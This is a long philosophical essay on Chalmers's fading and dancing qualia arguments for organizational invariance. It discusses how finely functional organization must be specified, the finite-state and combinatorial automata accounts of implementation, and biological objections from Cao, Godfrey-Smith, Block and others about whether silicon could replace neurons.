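If colour depends on a small area of the brain, this version also has the advantage of starting with an ordinary human brain. In the ten-step series, the noticeable change might come late, say between 60 and 70 per cent silicon. The person would then already be mostly silicon, and an opponent could doubt that what we know about human introspection applies to them.

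### The backup circuit and the switch

Suppose Chalmers and a second system, Bill, are the neighbouring pair. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one. Chalmers sees the apple as red and Bill sees it as blue.

Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so they stay in corresponding states, but a switch determines which one can affect the rest of the brain. At first, Chalmers presumably still sees red, because the backup has no effect on his processing. When someone flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over and the neural one becomes idle. Apart from that idle circuit, which the surgeons could destroy, he is now physically like Bill, so he should see blue. Flipping the switch back and forth would make red and blue "dance" before his eyes.

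Yet he notices nothing, because the rest of his brain receives exactly the signals it would have received without the flip. He doesn't jump, exclaim or lose his train of thought. He also doesn't judge that his qualia have just flipped, because, as with Searle's horrified patient, nothing in the system could correspond to that judgement. He stares at the apple with full attention while its apparent colour changes again and again, and he believes it has stayed the same. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible because he thinks a rational, attentive person can notice a large change in experience. He concludes that the experience would not change.

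He adds that if qualia could dance unnoticed, they might be dancing in all of us now. Molecules in the brain change constantly while its parts go on doing the same jobs. Natural selection favours properties that keep the brain working properly, but not those that make no difference to how it works. This is a serious worry for anyone who thinks experience depends on the exact molecular state of each neuron. It is less serious for someone who thinks experience only requires neural tissue, since a neuron that exchanges some of its molecules is still a neuron. Chalmers thinks functional organization is the only principled place to draw a line, whereas a biological theorist would draw it between living cells and chips.

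Surgeons could in principle perform the experiment. Chalmers says there would be no point, since he knows he would report a constant red, but he also says that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. It is hard to see how the report could be evidence about whether the colour changed, since the two circuits send the same signals and he would report a constant red either way.

### One subject or two

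Van Heuveln and colleagues agree that it would be very implausible for one person's qualia to dance unnoticed, but they deny that Chalmers has described such a person. In their version, the switch connects either Bob's own visual cortex or a silicon copy of it to the rest of his brain. They call the whole system with the neural cortex CarboBob and the one with the silicon cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees a red apple, and SiliBob sees a blue one. Perhaps flipping the switch only changes which of the two is speaking through Bob's mouth, so nobody's experience of the apple has changed without their noticing.

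They accuse Chalmers of confusing a change of experience with an experience of change. Suppose that a radio broadcast switches from a reporter in a red room to a reporter in a blue room. The experience behind the reports changes, but neither reporter sees a room change colour. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue in three ways that SiliBob, likewise, would not experience any change:

- Remembering a colour probably involves some of the same brain mechanisms as seeing it, and in this case those mechanisms are in the visual cortex. When SiliBob recalls how the apple looked a moment ago, he uses the silicon cortex, so he remembers it as blue.
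- Suppose that each flip replaces Bob's whole brain with a new copy in the other material and destroys the old brain. The silicon brain might just as well have come into existence without any earlier neural brain, so the neural brain's experiences make no difference to what SiliBob experiences.
- If SiliBob experienced a change, the experience would have to go with some physical state of his. But he is in the same physical state as he would be if the silicon cortex had been connected all along, and in that case he would experience no change.

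The charge of equivocation does not succeed as it stands, because Chalmers needs a change of experience within one subject, not an experience of change. He agrees that the subject is unaware of any difference, and this is exactly what he finds implausible. His argument succeeds if there is only one subject and an attentive person could not miss such a change, but it fails if there are two subjects.

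Van Heuveln and colleagues advise against counting the subjects. They think it equally reasonable to identify individuals by their physical make-up or by their functional organization, so any argument about the number would beg the question. This seems too even-handed when the replaced part is small. A patient who loses a little brain tissue in an operation does not become somebody else. And if Bob has a headache while someone flips the switch, the neurons involved in the headache carry on as before, yet on the two-subject view each flip would give the headache to a different subject. Replacing the whole brain is different, but Chalmers excludes such cases by keeping the replaced share small.

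The point about memory is harder to answer, and it applies even if Bob is the same person throughout. After the flip he sees blue and remembers blue, so his judgement that the colour has not changed agrees with everything he can see and recall. He is wrong only about his past experience, and Chalmers's principle that rational people can judge their current experience accurately does not exclude this error. To rule it out, Chalmers also has to assume that people can accurately remember how something looked a moment ago, even after a switch has replaced part of the mechanism they use to remember it.

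### Fred and Twin Fred

In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher John Hawthorne uses a similar case for a different purpose, to argue against people who reject physicalism but accept a direct reference theory of certain concepts of experience. On this theory, the content of a term is the thing it refers to. The standard objection, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, uses Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for the planet Venus. It is trivial that Hesperus is Hesperus, but people had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, so these seem to be two different thoughts. Some philosophers accept this objection for ordinary names but not for the concept a person forms by attending to an experience and thinking of it as "thus". They hold that the content of that concept is the kind of experience itself. Hawthorne counts Chalmers among them.

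Hawthorne imagines Fred and his physical duplicate, Twin Fred. Someone tells them both that the right half of their visual experience will change three or four times in the next five minutes without their knowing when. This is true only of Twin Fred, whose right half switches between red and blue, while Fred sees red throughout. After two minutes, each attends to the left half and thinks "thus is thus", using the same concept twice. After three minutes, each compares the left half with the right and hesitantly thinks "thus is thus" again. Both are correct, because Twin Fred's right half happens to be red. After four minutes they repeat the comparison, and Twin Fred is wrong because his right half is now blue.

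If the direct reference theory is correct, Twin Fred's thoughts at two and three minutes have the same content, because "thus" stands for the same kind of experience each time. Yet the first thought was trivially certain, while in the second he risked being wrong. A defender of the theory could say that the second was just as certain and that Twin Fred's hesitation was a failure of reason. Hawthorne finds this implausible, since Twin Fred has good reason to hesitate.

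This is not an objection to organizational invariance. Twin Fred needs to be possible only in the sense that opponents of physicalism think zombies are possible, and Hawthorne does not find it obvious that Twin Fred is. Chalmers thinks dancing qualia are logically possible but naturally impossible. If Hawthorne is right, Chalmers could give up direct reference and keep both claims.

But Hawthorne's case also suggests a way to remove memory from the dancing argument. Each side of the visual cortex mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field, so surgeons could install a backup circuit for the right half only. Suppose the subject looks at a plain red wall while someone flips the switch. On the opponent's assumptions, the left half of the wall still looks red to him and the right half now looks blue. He attends to both halves and judges that they are the same colour. He is not relying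 on memory, and it makes no difference whether he is the same person as before, because he is wrong about the experience he is having now.

An opponent could reply that colour experience depends on the visual system as a whole, so nobody could see each half of a wall in a different colour for this reason. Without this reply, the case is at least as hard to accept as Joe's. Schwitzgebel's reply about Joe could also be made here, since the parts of the brain that make the comparison receive the same signals as before.

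### Change blindness

People sometimes miss large changes in what they see, which psychologists call change blindness. For example, someone may not notice after a brief interruption that they are now talking to a different person. If visual experience includes all the detail it seems to include, large changes in experience can go unnoticed in healthy, rational people.

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, instead takes change blindness as evidence that visual experience is less rich than people think. As a test, he suggests fixing your gaze while somebody holds up objects at the edge of your visual field. You will find it hard to identify them or name their colours. The whole scene seems detailed because your eyes keep moving and pick up detail wherever they land, and you mistake information that is available for information that is already present.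 If Frankish is right, a person who misses a change may not have been experiencing the relevant detail.

Both interpretations pose some difficulty for Chalmers. If experience is rich, people can miss big changes in it. If it is sparse, many people are wrong about how much they experience, the sort of mistake he finds implausible in Joe.

Chalmers can still point to two differences. First, his claim about noticing concerns people who are attending to what changes, and in many cases of change blindness the person was not. (The exchanged conversation partner is a less clear case, since one can attend to a person without attending to their face.) Second, people can usually see the change once they know where to look, whereas his subject could know exactly when the switch would flip, concentrate on the apple and still find no difference. Change blindness is a reason to be less confident that people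 notice large changes in their experience, but it gives no example of a change that nobody could notice however hard they tried.

### The exceptions Chalmers allows

Chalmers admits four cases that the dancing argument does not exclude. He considers none of them attractive.

The first exception involves speed. If an isomorph runs much faster or slower than a brain, surgeons cannot put one of its circuits into the brain and expect everything to work. They could use a version of the isomorph that runs at the brain's speed, so the only remaining possibility is that a change of speed alone could invert qualia. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could. The exception would apply to a population organized like a brain, since people passing messages would be far slower than neurons.

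The dancing argument also does not address differences in history. Perhaps a person born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the Northern Hemisphere sees red. Flipping a switch cannot change where someone was born, although one could vary history along a fading series. Chalmers accepts that the past affects experience by leaving traces in the brain, but here birthplace would have to affect experience without leaving any physical trace, which he finds implausible.

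The argument also does not rule out very mild inversions, as the table shows. Between one dark red and a slightly darker red there may be nine intermediate shades, each indistinguishable from its neighbours. A person who switched between neighbouring shades would notice nothing, and that would not be strange. Something similar may already happen in ordinary life, since, as Hawthorne mentions, two colour samples might produce slightly different experiences that the viewer cannot tell apart. Chalmers replies that differences this small between isomorphs would hardly matter. He also thinks it would be odd if small inversions were naturally possible but larger ones were not.

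Finally, an inversion might occur at the edge of the visual field while a person was attending to something else. An opponent who relied on this exception would have to say that functional organization determines experience where the person is attending, and that something else helps determine it elsewhere. The inverted colour would presumably flip back whenever the person attended to it. Chalmers finds such a theory deeply unsatisfying. If Frankish's test is a good guide, there may also be little definite colour experience at the edge of vision to invert.

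### Which of the two arguments is stronger

In 1995, Chalmers thought the dancing argument was the stronger of the two, even against absent qualia. A series of systems leading from vivid experience to none should include two neighbours whose experiences differ noticeably. Surgeons could install one system's circuit in the other and make its experience alternate between vivid and tepid. He thought this was far harder to accept than Joe's condition, because the change would be sudden and striking and would happen while the person was watching.

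Mogensen agrees that this differs from the possible unnoticed gaps in ordinary experience, because the subject of the dancing argument is conscious throughout. But his reply to the fading argument also avoids the version with vivid and tepid experiences. On his view, flipping the switch might take a person from definitely having a vivid experience to a state where it is indeterminate whether they have it, but never to a tepid experience.

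According to Mogensen, Chalmers changed his ranking in a footnote to *The Character of Consciousness* (2010). Mogensen gives no reason for the change, but the problem of memory would be a good one. A person has to compare an experience with an earlier one to notice that it has changed. In the fading argument, Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, so an opponent cannot explain his error by saying that his memory changed along with his experience. The fading argument also does not depend on whether the same person exists before and after an operation, since Joe could have had a half-silicon brain from birth.

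However, Chalmers cannot replace the dancing argument with the fading one. The invariance principle requires isomorphs to have the same experiences, and the fading argument does not rule out that Robot sees blue wherever Chalmers sees red.

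## How fine the organization must be

Both of Chalmers's arguments concern functional isomorphs, and whether two systems are isomorphs depends on how finely one describes them. A woman and her silicon counterpart might match neuron for chip but not molecule for molecule. Chalmers counts a level of description as fine enough if the organization at that level determines the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, meaning what it would do in response to any input. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, and that a coarser level might be too.

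The invariance principle is stronger when organization is specified at a coarser grain, because more systems then count as having the same organization. Suppose a system's fine organization determines its coarse organization, as the activity of every neuron in a region determines what the region as a whole does. Then systems that match at the fine grain also match at the coarse grain, but systems that match at the coarse grain can differ at the fine one. So if coarse organization fixes experience, fine organization does too, but the reverse does not follow. At the finest grain, the principle in effect covers only physical duplicates, and hardly anybody denies that those have the same experiences.

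### Determining behaviour is too easy

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) describes two machines. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second carries out a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, outputting zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the result. No input would make their outputs differ, so the two machines have the same behavioural dispositions. A description with a single state and the rule "output zero" fully specifies the behaviour of both.

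One can shrink the description of any system in the same way. Put two of its states in the same group if, for every possible sequence of future inputs, they lead to the same sequence of outputs. Suppose that states s and t are in one group and that the system receives the input i. It gives the same output from either state. The states that come next also belong to one group, because if some later sequence of inputs could tell them apart, then i followed by that sequence would already have told s and t apart. The current group and the current input therefore determine the next group and the next output. In other words, the groups form an automaton with only one component, whose value is the current group. (The causal states of a later section come from a similar grouping.)

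A behavioural duplicate is a second system that would give the same outputs as the first for every sequence of inputs. Each state the duplicate can reach responds to future inputs exactly as the states in one of the groups do, so we can assign it to that group. The duplicate then satisfies all the automaton's rules, whatever happens inside it.

This automaton satisfies Chalmers's condition, since it determines everything the system is disposed to do. It also counts as a functional organization by his definition, which allows a single component. A behavioural duplicate of a conscious person therefore shares the person's functional organization at a "fine enough" grain and is in the corresponding state. If we read the condition literally, the invariance principle implies that any two systems with the same behavioural dispositions have the same experiences.

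Chalmers does not believe this. In his 1993 paper on computation, he wrote that mindless systems such as giant lookup tables might reproduce any behaviour, and that two mentally different systems can have the same behavioural dispositions. The literal reading would also make most of the detail in his replacement stories pointless, because it would not matter whether each chip did the same job as the neuron it replaced. Mogensen touches on the problem when he mentions that, on Chalmers's definition, replacing larger parts might also preserve fine-grained organization if behavioural capacities stayed the same. The condition is a reasonable minimum, but the principle needs a stronger one.

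### Finite-state automata and behaviourism

Putnam argued that functionalism collapses into behaviourism. He claimed that a system with the right inputs and outputs realizes every finite-state automaton with those inputs and outputs. If having a mind meant realizing the right automaton, it would then mean only behaving in the right way.

To assess this claim, Chalmers spells out what implementing such an automaton involves. A finite-state automaton has a set of inputs, a set of internal states and a set of outputs. For each state S and input I, it has a rule

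(S, I) → (S′, O)

which gives the next state S′ and the output O. A physical system implements the automaton if one can assign the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's in such a way that every rule holds as a causal conditional. Whenever the system is in a state assigned to S and receives an input assigned to I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state assigned to S′ and to produce an output assigned to O.

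Putnam's construction does not meet this standard, because it fits only the sequence that occurred. But Chalmers found that the construction works if the system also has a memory that lists all the inputs so far and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it.

Different sequences of inputs leave different lists in the memory, so one can assign each list to the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. If the automaton cannot reach some states from its starting state, other dial positions can serve as further starting points. All the conditionals then hold, including those for inputs that never arrive. A machine that always outputs zero therefore implements the automaton that tests for primes once it has a memory and a dial attached, even though nothing in it tests for primes. Chalmers remarks that two people with the same behaviour would implement the same automata as long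 as each carried a dial in their pocket and a video camera to record their inputs.

He also gives an argument for the collapse that Putnam had not used. By a standard theorem, if the outputs of two finite-state automata depend on their inputs in the same way, both automata implement a common simpler automaton with that dependence. The argument also requires an assumption about cognitive systems that implement both a simple automaton and a more complicated one that implements the simple one. If each is enough to produce the system's behaviour, the system is assumed to owe its cognitive properties to the simple one, which makes the extra structure irrelevant. It follows that two systems with the same behaviour have the same cognitive properties, if they have these properties by implementing finite-state automata. Avoiding this result requires either denying that the extra structure is irrelevant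 or giving up finite-state automata as the basis of cognition.

Chalmers abandons the automata, which he thinks fail because each of their states is a single label with no internal structure, whereas a brain's state consists of the states of many interacting parts.

### Automata with parts

A combinatorial-state automaton replaces the single label with a list of component values, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. The rule for each entry can depend on the whole list and the inputs, but often depends on only a few neighbouring entries. Inputs and outputs can also be lists.

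To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate part for each entry, and Chalmers stipulates that these parts occupy distinct physical regions. The physical states of each part correspond to the values of its entry, and the causal conditionals must hold for every combination of values and inputs.

The two-component lamp device shows why he needs this stipulation. In the box that works the same lamp with a single dial, the positions P, Q, R and S stand for the joint states 0,0; 0,1; 1,0; and 1,1. Without the stipulation, one could say that A is at 1 whenever the dial is at R or S, and B is at 1 whenever it is at Q or S. The box would then count as having two components, although it has only one dial. In the same way, any implementation of a finite-state automaton would also count as an implementation of the corresponding combinatorial one, and the distinction between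 them would disappear. The rule about regions prevents this, because no part of the box holds the value of A and nothing else.

The rule that each component must have its own region may be too strict. Computers with virtual memory store a variable's value in different places at different times, depending on where space is free, and use pointers to track it. Such a variable has no region of its own, yet seems to be a genuine component of the computation. Chalmers suggests that a weaker requirement of independence might be enough, but does not specify one.

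Every finite combinatorial automaton has a finite-state automaton with the same inputs and outputs, so the list of components adds no computing power. Chalmers prefers the combinatorial kind mainly because it is much harder to implement. Implementing it requires causal interaction among separate parts, so it captures a system's organization at a finer grain. Chalmers adds that a description in terms of parts usually explains more and is closer to familiar abstract machines. For example, each square of a Turing machine's tape can be treated as a component. The framework also covers machines with infinitely many components.

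The memory trick does not easily work against these automata. Suppose a system with three components goes from [a, b, c] to [aI, bI, cI] when it receives the input I, so that each component keeps its own record. The first component's next state then depends only on its own past, but the automaton's rules will almost certainly require it to depend on the other two as well. Every component would therefore have to record the whole previous state, which gives [abcI, abcI, abcI]. The records would roughly triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe.

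Chalmers concedes that even such an impossibly large system should not count as an implementation, and that his definition therefore needs another condition. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, which would exclude systems that rely on a huge number of unrelated cases, but he does not work this out.

### Brown's objection

In *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, the philosopher Curtis Brown (2012) doubts that combinatorial automata are models of computation in the usual sense, because they do not show clearly which algorithm a system follows and they are too powerful. They can perform any computation in a single step, and without restrictions that Chalmers has not specified, they could even "compute" uncomputable functions.

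These complaints matter less to the invariance principle than to a theory of computation. The principle needs a way to describe causal organization, and the description doesn't have to display an algorithm. The worry about uncomputable functions applies to infinite automata, which Chalmers agrees need restrictions, and a brain has a finite number of neurons. But the possibility of single-step computations does matter for grain. Because a component's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, one part of a combinatorial automaton can contain a great deal of processing that the description doesn't show.

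Brown also argues that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations, very similar to the ones Chalmers introduced them to avoid. This would be awkward for Chalmers, who relies on such automata to describe a blind, deaf and paralysed person who still has a mind. Chalmers had already shown that anything with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without inputs. A similar result could plausibly hold for automata whose states have parts.

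If nobody ever presses the button of the lamp device, its rules take 1,0 to 0,1 and 1,1 to 0,0, and leave the other two joint states unchanged. Two separate boxes, one for A and one for B, can go through the same sequences without affecting each other. Each box contains a clock and a dial with one position for each of the four possible starting states. Suppose both dials are set to "1,0". At the first tick, the first box counts as being at 1 and the second at 0. From the next tick on, the first counts as being at 0 and the second at 1. Suitable assignments for the other dial positions produce the right sequences from the other starting states.

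This works only while the two dials agree. Set the first to "1,1" and the second to "0,0", and the boxes start with A at 1 and B at 0. The rules require B to flip, but the second box cannot respond to the first, so B stays at 0. Chalmers's 1996 definition requires that each component be free to take any of its values whatever the others are doing, so by that definition the boxes do not implement the automaton. His 1993 paper is more lenient and ignores physical states that a system cannot reach from certain starting points. Under that version, the boxes would qualify if somebody locked the two dials together. The invariance principle needs the stricter version, which requires the right response even to combinations that may never occur.

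### Which parts to count

Replacing finite-state automata with combinatorial automata does not by itself stop functional organization from reducing to behaviour. A finite-state automaton is a combinatorial automaton with one component, so every behavioural duplicate of a person still shares at least one combinatorial automaton with that person. Chalmers must therefore also claim that some structure beyond what is needed to produce the behaviour matters to experience. He has good reason to claim this if experience depends on how a system produces its behaviour, but that reason does not come from the formalism.

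Requiring at least two components would not help much. Chalmers observes that the brain's two hemispheres probably realize a simple two-component organization. If one divided each hemisphere's states finely enough, this organization might determine all of a person's behaviour. But a system could have the same organization even if neither of its two parts contained anything like a network of neurons.

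In the 1993 paper, the relevant level is one "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior". This is an improvement because it distinguishes the box with the dial from the original device, which produces the lamp's behaviour by a different causal route. But a hand movement has many true causal explanations, in terms of brain regions, neurons, or the channels that let ions into neurons. Chalmers accepts that a physical object has no single correct computational description, since anything that implements a complex automaton also implements many simpler ones.

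The online essay *Is the mind a program?* gives a condition that a level of description must meet to be suitable for simulating a brain. The level must be causally closed, meaning that one can predict its later states from its earlier ones without lower-level details. For example, a description that includes only which neurons are firing is closed only if earlier firing is enough to predict later firing. Chalmers's definition of functional organization already implies something similar, because the rules for the components may mention only inputs and the states of components. So if the concentration of some chemical changes how a neuron responds, the description has to include that concentration, either as part of the neuron's state or as another component. Closure rules out descriptions that omit too much, but it does not pick out a single level, since the one-component automaton for behaviour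 is also closed.

The replacement stories give a more definite answer. If the arguments succeed, they support the invariance principle for organization at the level of the parts that the chips replace. Chalmers could therefore drop the condition about behaviour and specify neurons, plus anything else that affects how they respond.

Chalmers would still have to say how precisely the chip must match the neuron. A combinatorial automaton gives each component a finite number of values, whereas voltages and concentrations in the brain seem to vary continuously. Chalmers replies that a discrete description can approximate a continuous process as closely as one likes. The brain is also noisy, so anything important to thought is unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. A discrete copy might not do exactly what a given brain did on a given occasion, but it would do something the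 brain could have done with slightly different noise.

This is a good answer about thought and behaviour. It extends to experience only if differences no larger than the noise also have no noticeable effect on experience. This is hard to deny, because otherwise ordinary noise could make everybody's qualia dance.

### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

A neuron that only added up the signals it received and fired when the total was high enough would be easy to copy. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how far real neurons depart from this simple picture. They trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. The networks had to predict the model's output, millisecond by millisecond, from the signals arriving at its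 synapses. A close imitation required a network with five to eight layers. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The result shows that a single neuron's response to its inputs is complicated, but that something with a very different structure can imitate it. It does not settle whether a chip could replace a living neuron, because the network copied a computer model of a neuron rather than a cell. It also copied only the electrical response, leaving out the chemical signals a neuron sends and the ways it changes with use.

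These omissions are central to the case made by the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. Multiple realizability is the claim that systems with very different physical constitutions can have the same kind of mental state. Cao is a functionalist and accepts that mental states depend on what the brain's parts do. But she argues that those parts do so much that few other materials could do the same, and several of her examples bear directly on the chip:

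- A neuron's activity alters its own internal state, and so changes how it will respond later. Cao therefore counts these internal changes among its outputs.
- Some neurons release nitric oxide, which diffuses through the surrounding tissue and can affect cells to which they have no synaptic connection.
- ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between them, so one cannot cleanly separate the brain's information processing from its metabolism.
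- Astrocytes, which are a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

Chalmers's set-up already allows for glial cells and chemical signals, and his definition allows components to affect one another without a synapse. One could add all of Cao's examples to the list of components and rules, which would make the organization much finer than a diagram of neurons and their connections.

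The greater difficulty is deciding which units the chips should replace, because whether something counts as a copy of a neuron depends on that choice. Cao points out that the relevant unit may sometimes be smaller than a neuron. A single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can produce local spikes that release neurotransmitter nearby but rarely affect the rest of the cell. If dendrites are the components, a chip that copies the neuron as a whole may still have the wrong organization. The artificial networks that imitated the pyramidal cell have this problem, because their layers don't correspond one to one with its dendrites.

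Cao also doubts that a copy could run fast enough. Simulating how two proteins interact, even for less than a millisecond, takes an enormous amount of computation. She thinks the laws of nature might prevent a chip from simulating many such interactions in the time and space available to a neuron. In her view, speed matters to function because many mental states depend on responding in time to other processes or to the world.

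A defender of the chip can reply that the chip needs to reproduce only a neuron's effects on other components, not every interaction between the neuron's proteins, and that most of those interactions may make no difference at the chosen grain. A defender can also point out that Chalmers's definition of functional organization mentions the order of steps but not how long they take. A system that worked a million times more slowly could still be an isomorph, provided that its inputs arrived equally slowly. Cao's point about speed therefore counts against a silicon brain that could take over control of a human body, but it does not rule out a slow isomorph, such as a system of marks on paper, unless speed is itself part of the organization that matters.

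### Storms of molecules and degrees of similarity

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, reaches a similar position from the physics of living cells. The chemical processes that keep a cell alive happen in water at the scale of nanometres, where matter does not behave like the parts of an ordinary machine. Water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell's working parts are subject to forces much stronger than any they can exert, and they work by biasing random motion in useful directions. Each part also has many side effects of different sizes.

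Godfrey-Smith uses this description partly to weaken an intuition from Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts pushing one another, with nothing that could explain perception. Godfrey-Smith answers that the inside of a living cell is very unlike a mill, so intuitions about mills are a poor guide to what cells can produce. His description also makes it less obvious that a neuron has a single local function that one could write down and transfer to a chip. Like Cao, he thinks a functionalist can reject the usual claims about multiple realizability, because the details of the material affect what the system does.

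Copying may still be possible, because random motion inside a neuron can average out, leaving the neuron as a whole fairly regular. The cell's survival depends on such regularity. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who similarly suggests that living systems keep their functional patterns while their small parts constantly change, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape. The important patterns may therefore be visible only at a level above the single cell, and they might be easier to realize in another material than the details of each neuron. Cao agrees that descriptions at this level would be useful, but doubts that another material could realize the patterns they describe. She is more hopeful about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, which artificial systems have sometimes done quite well.

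In a later talk, Godfrey-Smith (2023) goes further and says that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in different hardware does not really make sense. He now thinks functional similarity is a matter of degree, and credits Cao's influence for his change of mind. If he is right, the invariance principle as Chalmers states it may never apply to a brain and a machine, because it does not cover systems that are merely similar.

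A weaker principle, that systems with very similar organization have very similar experiences, could cover them. Chalmers's arguments would give it some support for a single replacement, because someone whose experience changed drastically after a tiny change in functioning would be nearly as badly mistaken about it as Joe. They would support it less for a complete replacement. Each of a hundred billion chips might be almost right, but the small errors could add up, and the final system might not behave or think much like the original person. An opponent could then attribute any loss of experience to the change in organization, without claiming that the material itself matters.

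### Biological naturalism and the conditional principle

Biological naturalism, a term from Searle, is the view that consciousness depends on biological features. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms and that the right computations alone are unlikely to be enough. In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), Ned Block contrasts theories that tie consciousness to computational roles with theories that tie it to the biological mechanisms that fill those roles. He defends the possibility that the mechanisms themselves matter, so that a robot could carry out the same computations as a person and still have no experience.

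Block and Cao can reach the same verdict about a silicon machine for different reasons. Cao would say that the machine lacks the organization of a brain, because silicon cannot do everything that neurons and glia do. Block could grant the machine that organization and still doubt that it was conscious. Only Block's doubt conflicts with the invariance principle. Cao states that her argument is compatible with the principle, which does not say that different materials can have the same organization. She acknowledges that very fine-grained functionalism pushes towards the view that only biological creatures have minds like ours.

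Mogensen also notes that the principle could be true even if any possible isomorph of a human brain had to be made of neurons, glia and the like. In that case, facts about silicon would have no bearing on whether the principle is true.

But the principle would then tell us much less. If the laws of nature do not allow silicon isomorphs of people, "every silicon isomorph of a person is conscious" is true only because there can be no such isomorphs, and "no silicon isomorph of a person is conscious" is true for the same reason. The principle could no longer support the ambitions of artificial intelligence, as Chalmers hopes it will. It would also no longer separate his view from Block's. They disagree about systems that have a brain's organization without its biology, and if such systems are impossible, the two views agree about every system that could exist.

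Both arguments for the principle would also lose their main example, because they need silicon parts with the same local functions as neural ones. If there can be no such parts, nobody could be in Joe's position, and switching between neurons and silicon could not make anyone's qualia dance. An opponent of the principle would not have to accept either outcome that Chalmers finds implausible.

Chalmers replies that the obstacle might be a technicality, such as a lack of room in the skull for the chips, and that a technicality should not weaken the argument. He adds that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary if organization fixed experience for those systems but not for others. The reply works against someone who objects only that the surgery is impractical. It works less well if the only possible replacements are other living cells,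 because a biological naturalist can agree that swapping one neuron for another that does the same job leaves experience unchanged.

Chalmers could avoid this outcome by choosing a coarser grain. A silicon system that cannot match every neuron might still match larger groups of neurons, in which many of the molecular details cancel out. The principle would then apply to more machines, but it would also be a stronger claim, and the neuron-by-neuron arguments would not be enough to establish it. In those arguments, each neuron's neighbours keep working as before, whereas a device that replaced a larger part of the brain could change everything inside that part.

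## Replacing larger parts of the brain

In both of Chalmers's arguments, a person's remaining neurons work as before because the substitute sends them the same signals as the part it replaced. How the substitute produces those signals doesn't affect the neurons. Chalmers requires only that the chip have the right input/output function. A digital chip works differently from a neuron, so even the first replacement preserves only what the part does at its boundary, where it exchanges signals with the rest of the system.

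If the internal workings of a substitute for one neuron do not matter, perhaps those of a substitute for a billion neurons, or for a whole brain, do not matter either. The two arguments would then support the view that any machine that behaves like a person in all circumstances has a person's experiences. Chalmers does not believe this, so he needs the arguments to fail once the replaced part reaches some size between a single neuron and a whole brain.

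### A lookup table for vision

A lookup table is a good test case because its internal workings are so unlike a brain's. It stores an output for every input it could receive and finds the right one by searching. Parts of the brain respond differently depending on what has happened before, so a table that replaces one also has to keep track of the past. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes one way to do this, using a computer that runs a workbook of very many spreadsheets. The computer finds the current input in the first column of the open sheet and sends the output listed beside it in the second. The third column gives the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, a given input would always lead to the same output, and the system could not learn.

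Pelczar's workbook replaces a whole brain, but a smaller one could replace a part. Suppose surgeons replace one of a woman's visual regions, about a tenth of her brain, with a workbook that has the same local function. At the basketball game, the rest of her brain receives the same signals it would have received without the surgery. She describes the uniforms as usual and judges that she is seeing bright yellow.

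If a workbook cannot support visual experience, she sees faded colours or none. Yet she hears the crowd, feels her headache, reasons well and is paying attention. She is as wrong about what she sees as Joe is about everything he experiences, so anyone who finds Joe's case implausible should find hers implausible too. The dancing argument also applies. Surgeons could install the workbook as a backup and flip a switch between it and the neurons. The yellow would then come and go without her noticing, even while she looked straight at it. The workbook replaces a tenth of the brain, well below the share at which Chalmers thinks the switch might create a new person.

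Zuboff makes an argument of this kind in *What Is a Mind?*. He imagines replacing the visual cortex with a gadget of wires and transistors, which need only affect the rest of the brain as the cortex would have. In another version, similar to the earlier red wall case, a mad surgeon replaces just the left half. All the next day, the victim treats things as looking the same on both sides. Zuboff thinks it absurd to suppose they look radically different. He adds that if the gadget inverted the colours on one side, they would clash with the victim's visual memories, which the surgeon has not altered.

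Zuboff makes a stronger claim for this argument than Chalmers does for his. Zuboff thinks we can know by reflection alone that the experience stays the same, because otherwise we could not be certain that the person's speech stays the same. But we are certain about the speech only because we have stipulated that the speech centre receives the same signals, and that stipulation leaves open which experiences go with them. Chalmers's claim that a mismatch between experience and speech would be very unlike anything we know is easier to defend.

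Zuboff describes how, after damage to the connections between the visual cortex and the speech centre, a patient may honestly say that he is blind, or describe something that is not there, while he uses sight to move around and handle objects. Zuboff replies that this patient's functions disagree, since his movements reflect what he sees and his speech does not. A gadget with the right local function would cause no such disagreement. The patient is therefore not an example of experience changing while all functioning stays the same, though he shows that a sincere report about vision can be wrong.

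Someone who accepts the arguments for chips but not for workbooks could object that the workbook changes the organization inside the region, so the woman, unlike Joe, is not isomorphic to a healthy person at the level of neurons. On this view, she may have a defect that makes her wrong about what she sees, as people with blindness denial are. But she reasons as well as Joe does, and she does not confabulate. Her supposed defect lies entirely inside a region that sends the right signals, and a biological theorist could say the same about Joe's chips. If hidden differences inside a part can make a rational person wrong about her experience, it is hard to see why only differences in wiring, and not in material, could do this.

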